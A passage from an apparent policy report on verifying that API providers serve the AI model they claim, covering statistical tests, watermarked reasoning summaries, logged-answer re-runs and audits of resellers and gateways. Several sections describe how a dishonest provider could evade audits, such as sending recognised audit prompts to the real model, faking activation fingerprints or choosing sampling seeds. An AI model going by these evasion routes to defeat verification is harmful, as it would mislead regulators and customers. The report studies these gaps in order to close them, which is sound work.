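Models from another family were easier to detect. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced either model in 10% of requests, the test caught it essentially every time. The MMD and rank tests, calibrated on the same range of honest configurations, had no power against the main substitutes in the short-answer settings. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced the better-performing test, and both other methods had to be adapted for it, but the result is plausible. The MMD and rank tests measure how far a whole sample has shifted, and a threshold loose enough to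 pass every honest configuration makes a 10% mixture hard to detect.

API-TAIL rarely detected the substitute when it was Qwen3.6-27B served on the developer's own platform and the answers were long and generated at default settings. Its power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted. When another provider served the same release, power was 0.69 with 200 requests and 10% diverted. Both hosts were presumably running the same weights, so whether an auditor notices a substitute can depend on how it is configured. A change of release is also likely in practice, since a provider could serve an unapproved update under an approved name without intending fraud.

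The false-alarm figures also rest on the assumption that the endpoints classed as honest were in fact honest. Mei and colleagues could not inspect the weights, and relied on the providers' documentation and a short check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting.

### Why honest providers look different

Most of the work in these tests goes into telling a different model from the same model run in a different way. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured the effect of changing only the serving software, keeping the weights, precision and kind of processor the same and always picking the most likely token. One small reasoning model's scores on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. With one popular serving program, the model gave a different answer from the standard version on 27% of the questions. Some of the differences came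 from the programs' default settings and others from rounding in faster numerical code, where one changed token early on can lead to a completely different answer. The model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 percentage points.

Comparing answers word for word does not work. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero and never got exactly the text that their own copy of the model produced.

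System prompts have an even larger effect. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added prompts of the kind providers use to otherwise unchanged models. The MMD test wrongly rejected 67% of them and the rank test 53%. The paper's own test ignores wording and looks at which tool a model chooses, because a system prompt changes a model's phrasing more than its choice of tools. For example, the test offers a model three interchangeable calendar programs with different names and asks it to schedule a meeting. After 50 tries in each of 20 situations, it compares how often the endpoint and the reference copy pick each tool. The test told apart all 630 pairs of different models tried, and its false-alarm rate under added prompts was 7%.

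Changing a model's reasoning settings can also make it look like a different model. Kimi K2.5 normally reasons before it answers. When Parikh turned this off at several providers, every copy that returned usable answers matched the older Kimi K2 more closely than Kimi K2.5's own profile. An auditor who saw only the answers could not tell whether a provider had turned off reasoning or substituted the older model.

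Some approved services mix models by design. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. An auditor whose prompts triggered the classifier would see the same pattern as partial substitution, and would have to know about the arrangement in advance to discard those answers.

Which configurations a regulator counts as honest is partly a policy decision. A customer may accept any of them, whereas a regulator may have approved a model only with its safety prompt and within a certain range of precision. A narrow range allows a lower threshold that catches more substitutes, but it also flags more providers whose only fault is an unusual default. Even one setting can matter a lot. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their range, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint for Qwen in 27% of audits with short answers.

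### What a flag is worth

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 10 are substituting another model, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a power of 0.69. The test flags about 50 of the 990 honest endpoints (990 × 0.05) and about 7 of the 10 substituting ones (10 × 0.69), and it misses the other three. Only about one flag in eight is correct, even though the test is fairly good, because honest endpoints far outnumber substituting ones.

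The regulator could test the flagged endpoints again. If the 50 false alarms were due to chance, 5% of them would fail a second time, leaving two or three, along with about five of the seven real substitutes (7 × 0.69). Two in three of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the two tests together would have missed half of all the substitutes.

False alarms are often not bad luck, however. If honest endpoint i has its own probability pᵢ of failing, the expected number that fail two tests is

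Σ pᵢ² = n (p̄² + v)

where n is the number of honest endpoints, p̄ is their average false-alarm rate, and v is the variance of the rate between endpoints. If every endpoint has the same 5% rate, v is zero and the result is about 2.5. Now suppose instead that 50 endpoints add their own system prompt and fail 99% of the time, while the other 940 never fail. The average is still 5%, but 49 honest endpoints fail twice.

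| | Honest endpoints flagged | Substituting endpoints flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 50 | 7 | 12% |
| Two tests, false alarms random | 2.5 | 5 | 66% |
| Two tests, same honest endpoints fail each time | 49 | 5 | 9% |

The last row is close to what Mei and colleagues observed. Of the 21 Qwen endpoints they examined, 20 failed at most 0.2% of audits with long answers. The other, whose provider documents adding its own system prompt, failed 99%. That endpoint accounts for nearly all of the 4.7% average failure rate, and repeating the audit would not clear it.

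Repeating a test also does little when the cause of a miss persists. An auditor could run API-TAIL every week against the developer-hosted Qwen release and keep missing it.

A second test helps more if it measures something different. An endpoint that fails on wording because of its system prompt will probably pass on tool choice. Unlike most customers, a regulator can also require the provider to declare its settings. The auditor then runs the reference copy with the declared prompt and repeats the comparison. If the declarations are accurate, the 49 honest endpoints each fail about 5% of the time, which brings the false flags back to two or three. A dishonest provider gains little by declaring a false prompt, because its answers would then have to match those of the approved model running under that prompt.

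Each audit cost Mei and colleagues less than $0.16 in request charges and took two to eight minutes on one processor, so auditing 1,000 endpoints serving models of that size would cost at most about $160 and take at most about 130 processor-hours. Most of the expense would come from investigating about 57 companies, 50 of them innocent.

### The reference copy and closed models

The rank test and API-TAIL both need the approved model's weights, because the auditor has to calculate how likely that model was to produce each token. This is easy for an open-weight model, which the auditor can download and run. The tests are therefore well suited to third-party hosts of open models, and researchers have already audited the live market.

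An auditor cannot download a closed model. The other methods need only a sample of its answers, which Wang and colleagues suggest taking from the developer's official service. When they tried this with nine OpenAI models, the test accepted two samples of the same model as a match every time and distinguished all 36 pairs of different models. An auditor could use the test to check a reseller that claims to offer one of these models, but not to check OpenAI itself, because if OpenAI changed a model, the reference sample would change too.

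Officials could avoid this by collecting their own dated sample of a model's answers when they approve it. Gao and colleagues note that an auditor can compare an endpoint with its own earlier answers, and Fable 5's return after government testing would have been a good occasion to collect some. But the sample would cover only the prompts officials thought to send, and they would need a new one after every change to the classifier or system prompt. A mismatch would also show only that the service had changed. To learn whether the weights were different, officials would need the developer to run comparisons for them or give a trusted laboratory a copy of the weights. Derivatives such as Composer 2 raise the same difficulty, because the public Kimi weights cannot serve as a reference for them.

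Outside tests also cover only the requests the auditor sends, and a provider may treat requests it suspects of being an audit differently from the rest. Zhu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues draw their prompts from ordinary conversations, partly to make an audit harder to recognise.

### Marking the reasoning summary

If a provider agrees to cooperate beforehand, an auditor can plant evidence of a model's identity in its text. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SUMMARK, which uses the short reasoning summary that some services show next to an answer. To enrol an approved model, the auditor needs trusted access to it once. A secret key selects about 30% of the vocabulary as that model's word list, with limited overlap between the lists of different models. The auditor then trains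 a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries, and the provider switches the add-on on only when the model writes summaries.

To check a summary, the auditor counts how many of its tokens are on the claimed model's list and converts the count into a score:

Z = (C − μ) / σ

where C is the count, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for summaries of that length, measured at enrolment. A score on the wrong side of the model's threshold suggests that another model wrote the summary. The auditor needs the summary, the claimed name and the key, but no weights or logs after enrolment.

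Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the method on four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, with substitutes writing half of the summaries. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, and 87% for the hardest pair of models. Ordinary watermarks did far worse because they show only that some marked model wrote the text. Marking the summaries had little effect on the quality of the answers. The method was less dependable at detecting quantization. It caught most 8-bit copies of the three larger models, but 4% to 45% of those of the smallest, depending on the subject. Heavy rewriting of the summaries weakened the mark.

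This suits a list of approved models in some ways. The government could make enrolment a condition of approval, and a banned model that no auditor had seen before would still be unlikely to carry an approved model's mark. But the four test models are tiny by current standards, and many services show no reasoning summary. The mark also identifies only the model that wrote the summary. A provider that produces answers and summaries in separate steps could pass the audit by having the approved model write a marked summary for another model's answer.

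## What live endpoints have been found to serve

Researchers have tested live endpoints since 2024, and in two of the main audits between a third and a half of the endpoints failed a test of whether they served the named model. The strongest evidence that endpoints served a different model concerns unofficial resellers, whose operators are hard to trace. Well-known hosts of open models also fail tests, but the known causes have usually been wrong settings or software faults. The auditors could not inspect the providers' machines, so their evidence about which model answered is indirect.

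### Resellers that are hard to trace

Many customers of shadow APIs, the undocumented resellers of closed models, are in places the developers don't serve, such as mainland China. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues looked for these services in code released with papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched other code on GitHub for the same API addresses and identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which had passed peer review.

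Between September and December 2025, the team audited three popular services, which it calls A, E and H. Each sold eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints. The team compared these with the developers' official services on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and law, and on harmful requests. To identify the models, it used LLMmap, an open-source tool that sends a fixed set of queries and reports which of 60 known models gives the most similar answers.

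Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) most resembled a model other than the one on sale. Another three matched the right model, but at an unusually large distance from its official answers. The 11 failures are not equally suspicious:

| Closest match | Endpoints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at two services |
| A more expensive model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |
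| An older or non-reasoning version | 3 | DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its ordinary chat model |

A reseller has little reason to send customers a more expensive model than they paid for, so some matches in the second row are probably mistakes between closely related models. Service A may be an exception, since it charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could have afforded to serve the newer version that its answers resembled. In a controlled test, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain all 11 failures.

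Even the matches with another developer's model are uncertain. GPT-5 at services A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official version on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 9 billion weights would be very unlikely to come so close, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, scored 3.33% in the team's test. Either the resellers sent only some requests to the small model, or the fingerprint was wrong.

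The largest drop in quality came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly, while the three resellers' versions averaged about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The three services' answers also matched Google's at nearly the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. The resellers may have bought from the same supplier, or the team's way of sending requests may have affected all three.

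Zhang and colleagues take lower accuracy, different refusals or irregular response times to show that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but not why. They report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they add that even this "supports but does not prove" which model answered. They call a claim about a model deceptive when the advertised name and the fingerprint disagree, whether or not the operator intended to deceive.

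For a regulator, the medical result is as worrying as the mismatches, because those endpoints would have passed a check of the weights alone. Resellers are also a poor place to test a model's safety. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions about 0.67, so a regulator who tested only the resellers would have underestimated the official model's risk.

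The operators would be hard to find. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Eleven used open-source resale software, so a closed service is easy to replace. Registration did not guarantee honesty. Four of the eight endpoints at H, the only service with a verifiable Chinese internet registration, failed the fingerprint check, compared with two at the unregistered E. Price was not measurably related to the loss of accuracy.

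China's rules for public AI services are of limited use when officials can't identify the operator. But 16 of the 17 services took payment through Alipay or WeChat, so those companies should have some record of who received the money. Developers could also help by searching their logs. An official could pay a service to answer a prompt containing a unique phrase, then ask OpenAI to look for that phrase. If OpenAI finds it, it can identify and close the reseller's account. If neither OpenAI nor any cloud company that hosts the model the service claims to sell has a record of the phrase, the answer probably came from a different model.

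### Commercial gateways

Gateways offer many developers' models through a single account, much as OpenRouter does. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They trained a classifier for each of 24 models on features such as the number of reasoning steps, answer length and correctness. They then counted how many of a gateway's answers the classifier attributed to the requested model.

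For GPT-5, the share was 97% on OpenAI's own service. Nine gateways offered the model, and five of them scored between 89% and 97%. The other four scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. If the classifier never mistook the substitute's answers for GPT-5's, a score of 48% would mean the gateway diverted about half its requests (1 − 48/97). But a lower reasoning setting could also reduce the score, because the classifier relies partly on how the model reasons.

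Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of these practices in the gateways' documentation, pricing pages or policies. They published only the first and last letters of the gateways' names, so customers can't use the results to choose a gateway. A regulator could ask for the full names and then require each gateway to say which providers had answered a sample of its requests. A gateway that had bought access from a dishonest reseller could unknowingly give a wrong answer, so officials might have to trace a request through several companies.

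Auditors who use a router also have to control which host receives their requests. *KBF* (2026), a study of another fingerprinting method, collected its reference answers through OpenRouter with the provider fixed and fallback routing turned off. Otherwise the reference might have mixed answers from several hosts.

### Established hosts of open models

In the first large audit of commercial hosts, in summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint at Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, but the team states in the paper that no provider learned of the work before publication.

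The test was fairly lenient. Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as honest, and failed an endpoint only if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected it at the 1% level. Some differences were still large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

That distance doesn't mean Perplexity was running another model. In the examples Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's three answers to one prompt all give the same publisher and year for a book, while the answers from Meta's weights vary. A lower temperature than the auditors requested would have this effect. Formatting can also cause failures. Zhu and colleagues, for example, had to restore a missing space before they could compare one host fairly.

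These companies have known owners and addresses, so a regulator could investigate them far more easily than the shadow APIs. An inspector could ask Perplexity for its temperature setting and probably resolve the question in an afternoon. Outside researchers can only guess, especially since the companies disclosed little. At the time of the audit, only Fireworks and Together AI had disclosed optimisations that change a model's answers. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar requests, and Together AI quantized some models.

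Hosts also change their endpoints after the first check. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They looked for sudden shifts in the average log-probabilities of the first token in each answer and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are published.

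Nobody outside the companies knows what most of these changes were. At least one was probably harmless, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. When the researchers asked some of the providers, Fireworks and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A regulator would need the legal power to demand an answer.

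The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a regulator monitoring 1,000 endpoints would have to explain more than two changes a day. Monitoring costs only about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but providers must return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter did so. In September 2025 OpenAI also began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, which makes this kind of check more expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers and reports trying it on 131 endpoints at 34 providers. A licence could avoid the problem by requiring providers to give auditors log-probabilities for short requests.

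### Genuine weights that work badly

Some developers of open models check how other companies host them. Moonshot released a test for hosts of Kimi in 2025 because the model's performance varied between providers and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test sends Moonshot's own set of prompts to a host, then compares the model's calls to outside tools, such as a search engine, with those on Moonshot's official service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*).

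Genuine weights can perform badly on this test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of his own copy of Kimi K2, which he ran on vLLM, a widely used serving program. In 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid, while his copy made only 218 valid calls. The main cause was that vLLM ignored an option that adds text to the end of the prompt to mark the start of the model's turn. Without this marker, Kimi often continued the user's text instead of replying to it. After he and Moonshot's engineers fixed this and a second formatting problem, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007.

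The remaining gap came largely from software that Moonshot runs around the model. Its service prevents Kimi from calling tools that the customer hasn't offered, and it corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model. vLLM did neither. A host running exactly the approved weights could therefore behave noticeably differently from the official service, and a regulator would have to decide which of the two it had approved.

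In 2026 Moonshot introduced a broader test with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many odd benchmark scores came from hosts that used the wrong sampling settings. In response, Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 in its own service whenever the model reasons before answering. It still found "widespread" differences between third-party hosts and its official service. The new test has six parts, including long mathematics problems that expose the effects of quantization, and a full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot promised to rank hosts publicly and to give them early access to new models so they could fix faults before release.

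Such a test would help a regulator distinguish a careless host from a dishonest one, because a host with the wrong settings can correct them and pass. Most of the test is public, however, so a dishonest host could recognise the questions and send only those to the real model. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it tests and has used the results to promote its own service. A government could use Moonshot's software but should run the test itself.

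### Developers' own services

Customers who buy directly from a developer can also get a different model from the one they chose. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that other models were answering them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that ChatGPT switched models message by message and would say which one was active if asked. By contrast, Anthropic's system notifies users when it passes a blocked Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8.

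Other cases were accidents. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote that three infrastructure faults had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and Anthropic took about a month to fix it. An auditor who sent 200 requests in the first weeks would have reached the wrong servers once or twice on average. Anthropic also said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, a possible reason for substitution that Cai and colleagues mention.

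xAI's chatbot Grok had more serious problems. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the version on X. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, and it explained them in posts on X afterwards. A hash of the weights would have shown nothing wrong. An inspector would have needed the history of the prompt and a record of who had changed it.

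Developers also adjust ordinary settings. An earlier study by the *API-TAIL* team found that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own service. This setting makes a model less likely to reuse words, so the published weights will produce somewhat different text on a host that doesn't apply it.

### Which differences a licence would have to permit

A licence that demanded identical answers would put nearly every host in breach, including the developers themselves. One that permitted any difference would allow a host to switch off a model's safety filters. The cases suggest terms between these extremes:

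| Difference | Where it occurred | Possible licence term |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Kimi hosts, Qwen's developer | Permit within a published range |
| Lower precision | Together AI | Permit down to a stated level, with disclosure |
| The host's own system prompt | A Qwen host, Grok | Permit if the host declares the prompt and every change to it |
| Another model for some requests | ChatGPT, Fable 5 | Permit if the other model is approved and users are told |
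| Reduced reasoning | Suspected at shadow APIs | Permit only with disclosure |
| Faults in serving software | Kimi on vLLM, Claude | Set deadlines for reporting and repair |
| An undisclosed model | Suspected at shadow APIs | Prohibit |

The term on system prompts would clear up false alarms like those raised against the Qwen host that adds its own prompt. The term on precision would be harder to enforce, because endpoints with 4-bit weights passed the *API-TAIL* test on short answers.

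Anthropic published the details of its errors voluntarily, and a regulator that fined companies for every misrouted request would discourage such disclosure. Officials would learn more by setting a short deadline for reporting faults and penalizing companies that hide them. They would also need records from inside the provider to tell a genuine fault from an excuse.

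## Re-running a sample of logged answers

A regulator with legal access to a provider's records can run a stronger test than any outside auditor can. It can require the provider to log each answer with everything needed to reproduce it, then have an auditor re-run a random sample on a reference copy of the approved weights. This test can detect 8-bit weights, which Cai and colleagues found nearly impossible to detect from text alone.

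The design comes from a security paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), on stopping an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers. In the paper's system, one server logs every request and answer, an isolated machine re-runs a random subset, and security staff investigate any large discrepancy. A regulator can use the same check to determine whether the approved model produced the logged answers.

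### What the provider records

To allow a re-run, each log entry would need the full prompt and answer, not just their fingerprints, along with an identifier for the model and its settings, and the random seed. The software generates the random numbers it uses for sampling from this seed, so an auditor who has it can repeat the draws. The identifier has to cover more than the weights. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for verifying commercial services, it also covers the number formats, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. For Fable 5, which passes some requests to another model, the entry would also need the safety classifier's decision, so that the auditor could check it by re-running the classifier.

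A dishonest provider might rewrite entries after learning which ones the auditor had picked, so each provider has to commit to its log before the auditor picks. The provider hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, forming a Merkle tree. It then sends the final hash to the regulator, perhaps every hour. Changing a single letter in any entry would change the final hash. To show later that an entry belongs to the log, the provider sends it with the neighbouring hashes on the path to the final hash. For a log of a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or about 960 bytes.

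The auditor must draw the sample after receiving the final hash, using random numbers that the provider can't predict. Otherwise, the provider could serve one model to customers and use another to produce evidence when the auditor asks for it. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) criticises an earlier verification method for allowing this.

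### Why identical weights give different answers

The auditor can't simply generate each answer again and compare the text, because computers round after every step of arithmetic, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

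The order depends on the type of processor, the software version and the number of other requests in the batch, which changes from moment to moment. In models that send each token to only a few parts of the network, other customers' requests can also affect which parts handle it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched the first run token for token in 16 of 20 cases.

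Special software can remove this variation on fixed hardware. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a method for settling disputes over such calculations, notes that this approach slows the calculations and takes engineering work, and many hosts use several kinds of processor. Recent audit methods therefore accept small numerical differences and check for larger ones.

The auditor feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the reference copy in one pass, which gives the model's probabilities at every position, given the logged text up to that point. The auditor doesn't generate the answer again because once one token differs, such as "the cat sat beside" instead of "the cat sat on", the two texts diverge and comparing them shows nothing. The single pass is also faster than generation, by 3 to 10 times according to Rinberg and colleagues, because the processor handles all positions together.

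### Checking the words against the seed

vLLM, the serving program, picks each token by adding a random number to every candidate's log-probability and choosing the highest total. The seed fixes the random numbers. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, the auditor repeats this with the reference copy's probabilities and calculates a margin for each token:

δ = (ℓₐ + T gₐ) − (ℓₚ + T gₚ)

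Here a is the token that the reference copy picks, p is the token in the log, ℓ is a token's log-probability, g is a token's random number and T is the temperature. If a and p are the same, δ is zero.

In the example of Australia's capital, suppose the seed gives "Canberra" 0.20, "Sydney" 2.60 and "Melbourne" −0.50, and the temperature is 1. Adding these numbers to the log-probabilities gives totals of 0.095, 0.07 and −4.41, so the reference copy picks "Canberra". On a different processor, rounding might raise the log-probability of "Sydney" from −2.53 to −2.50, which would give "Sydney" the highest total, 0.10. The auditor would then find "Sydney" in the log with a margin of only 0.025, which rounding can explain. If the log contained "Melbourne", the margin would be about 4.5, far more than rounding normally causes.

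The auditor caps extreme margins, then averages the margins over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They measured accuracy as the chance that a batch of altered answers scores higher than an honest batch, where 0.5 is guessing. For the largest model, accuracy exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens when the provider had cut the weights to 4 bits. Accuracy reached 0.998 with about 3,000 tokens when the weights were intact but the provider stored the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. They did not test a deliberate swap to another model, which should be easier to detect because the probabilities differ more.

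The audit was least accurate at detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. On the largest model, with honest answers pooled from different types of processor, accuracy was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough. A regulator could therefore require providers to declare their hardware, or run the audit on the same type of machine as the provider.

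Running a model in different software can also change its answers. Honest answers from the largest model in Hugging Face's program differed from the vLLM reference about as much as answers produced with the 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face answers out of their main honest baseline. A regulator would have to do the same, and a provider that used Hugging Face's program would then fail.

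The seed makes cheating much harder. Without it, an auditor can check only whether the words are about as likely as they should be, and a provider using 4-bit weights can pass that check by adjusting the temperature. The seeded test still caught the 4-bit weights after that adjustment. But a provider that can choose the seed could still pass off an answer of a word or two as the approved model's. The approved model says "Sydney" 8% of the time, so a provider that wanted that answer could find a seed that produces it in about a dozen tries and log that seed. Long answers would take far too many tries. The regulator could stop providers from choosing seeds by issuing a key from which they must calculate each request's seed.

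At temperature zero there is no random draw, so outsiders can use the method without a log. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies hosting a small Llama model. Groq's answers fitted its claim of nearly 16-bit precision, and Silicon Flow's fitted its advertised 8 bits. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap and suggests that the method can detect an altered prompt. A dishonest host could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero, but an audit of logged production traffic would expose this.

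### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A provider can also record some of the numbers the model calculates to produce each token. These show differences even when the tokens match, so an auditor needs to check far fewer tokens.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. It compresses the values and their positions to 258 bytes, about 8 bytes per token. Making this record added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. The auditor recalculates the values and counts how many of the 128 differ in size by a factor of two or more. Across different processors and software, honest runs had at most 28 such mismatches. Using a different model produced at least 125, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least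 67. With the limit at 38, the test made no errors.

Ong and colleagues tested only a few models and settings, and warn that small changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit weights was also small. Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, addresses this precision problem by compressing the whole layer's activations with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. It detected 4-bit weights with an accuracy above 0.999 from two tokens.

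A provider can get around fingerprints by letting another model write the answer, running the approved model over the finished text, and recording the approved model's fingerprints, which will then match. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this takes as much computing as the provider wanted to save. That should deter a provider trying to cut costs, but one whose customers want a banned model's answers may accept the extra computing, so this weakness matters more to a regulator than to a customer. The seed check would catch the substitution, because the approved model would have picked different words.

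| Method | Provider records | Extra storage per token | Detected in tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seed | Almost none | 4-bit weights, 8-bit working memory, wrong seed | Small temperature changes on mixed hardware |
| TOPLOC | 128 largest values every 32 tokens | 8 bytes | Another model, altered prompt, 16-bit in place of 32-bit | Text written by another model |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed final layer | 0.4 to 30 bytes for near-perfect detection of 8-bit working memory | 4-bit weights, 8-bit working memory | Text written by another model |

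Fingerprints have already been used in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with computing power from many parties who did not trust one another. Validators used TOPLOC to check the contributors' work up to 100 times faster than the contributors had produced it. Contributors did not know which results would be checked, and they lost rewards for bad results.

### How many answers to check

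Let f be the share of logged answers that did not come from the approved model, and d the chance that one check catches such an answer. A random check finds a violation with probability fd, so the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are wrong and checks always catch a wrong answer, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 460 checks have a 99% chance. If checks catch a wrong answer only half the time, it takes about 600 to reach 95%. The table shows roughly how many checks give a 95% chance in other cases.

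| Share of answers that are wrong | Each check catches all | Catches half | Catches 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 3 million |

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so a provider with a billion answers a day needs no more checks than one with a million. But the regulator must score each answer separately, because averaging over the whole sample would hide a few wrong answers among many good ones. With separate scoring, d may be well below 1 for a short answer.

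False alarms limit how strictly a regulator can read the results. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit with 3,000 checks a day and estimates that each check wrongly flags an honest answer less than once in 100,000 times. At that rate, an honest provider would have up to a 3% chance of being flagged each day, or up to about one flag a month. The audit therefore allows three flags a day, which brings the daily risk of failing an honest provider below one in ten million. If a provider cheats on 10% of answers and a check catches 1 in 100 of those, the provider would exceed the limit on at least 30% of days. Its chance of staying within the limit for a whole month is less than 1 in 40,000.

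An auditor can find a few customers who use a banned model more easily by re-running one or two answers from every account than by sampling from the whole log. Nearly all of those customers' answers would fail the check. If their answers make up one in a million of the whole log, sampling from it would take 3 million checks.

### Customers' privacy

A complete log would hold everything that customers typed, including medical questions and company secrets. Some services, such as OpenRouter, keep much less by default. A new store of conversations would also attract thieves and, in some countries, police. This privacy risk is the most serious objection to log audits. Sampling only partly addresses it, because the provider has to keep all of the hundreds of millions of answers until the auditor has drawn the sample, even if the auditor reads only 300.

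The regulator can reduce the harm by limiting how long providers keep the text. If the auditor draws a sample every day, the provider can delete the rest of that day's text and keep only the hashes. The provider needs to add a random string to each entry before hashing it, or anyone who guessed a short prompt could confirm it from its hash. The re-run can also take place in the provider's building, on an isolated machine that outputs only scores. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, so that staff look at an account only after its count passes a limit.

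Customers may also have a right to have their text deleted before an audit. A provider could delete incriminating entries and claim that customers had requested it. The hash would remain, so the auditor would still know that an entry had existed. The regulator could treat missing entries as failed checks once they exceed a normal rate.

In Guo and colleagues' design, the auditor sends its own requests through an ordinary account, then reveals its identity and asks the provider to prove how it produced the answers. The audit uses no customers' text, but it never reaches an account that the provider has set up for a customer who wants a banned model. A regulator that chose this design would give up some enforcement to protect privacy.

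### Closed weights and the reference copy

Checking a quantized model takes an extra step even when the approved weights are public, because quantization changes the file's hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that one compiler setting makes a popular quantization program produce identical files on all the platforms tested. With that setting, an auditor could quantize the approved weights and check that the result has the same hash as the host's file. The setting was not the default as of September 2026.

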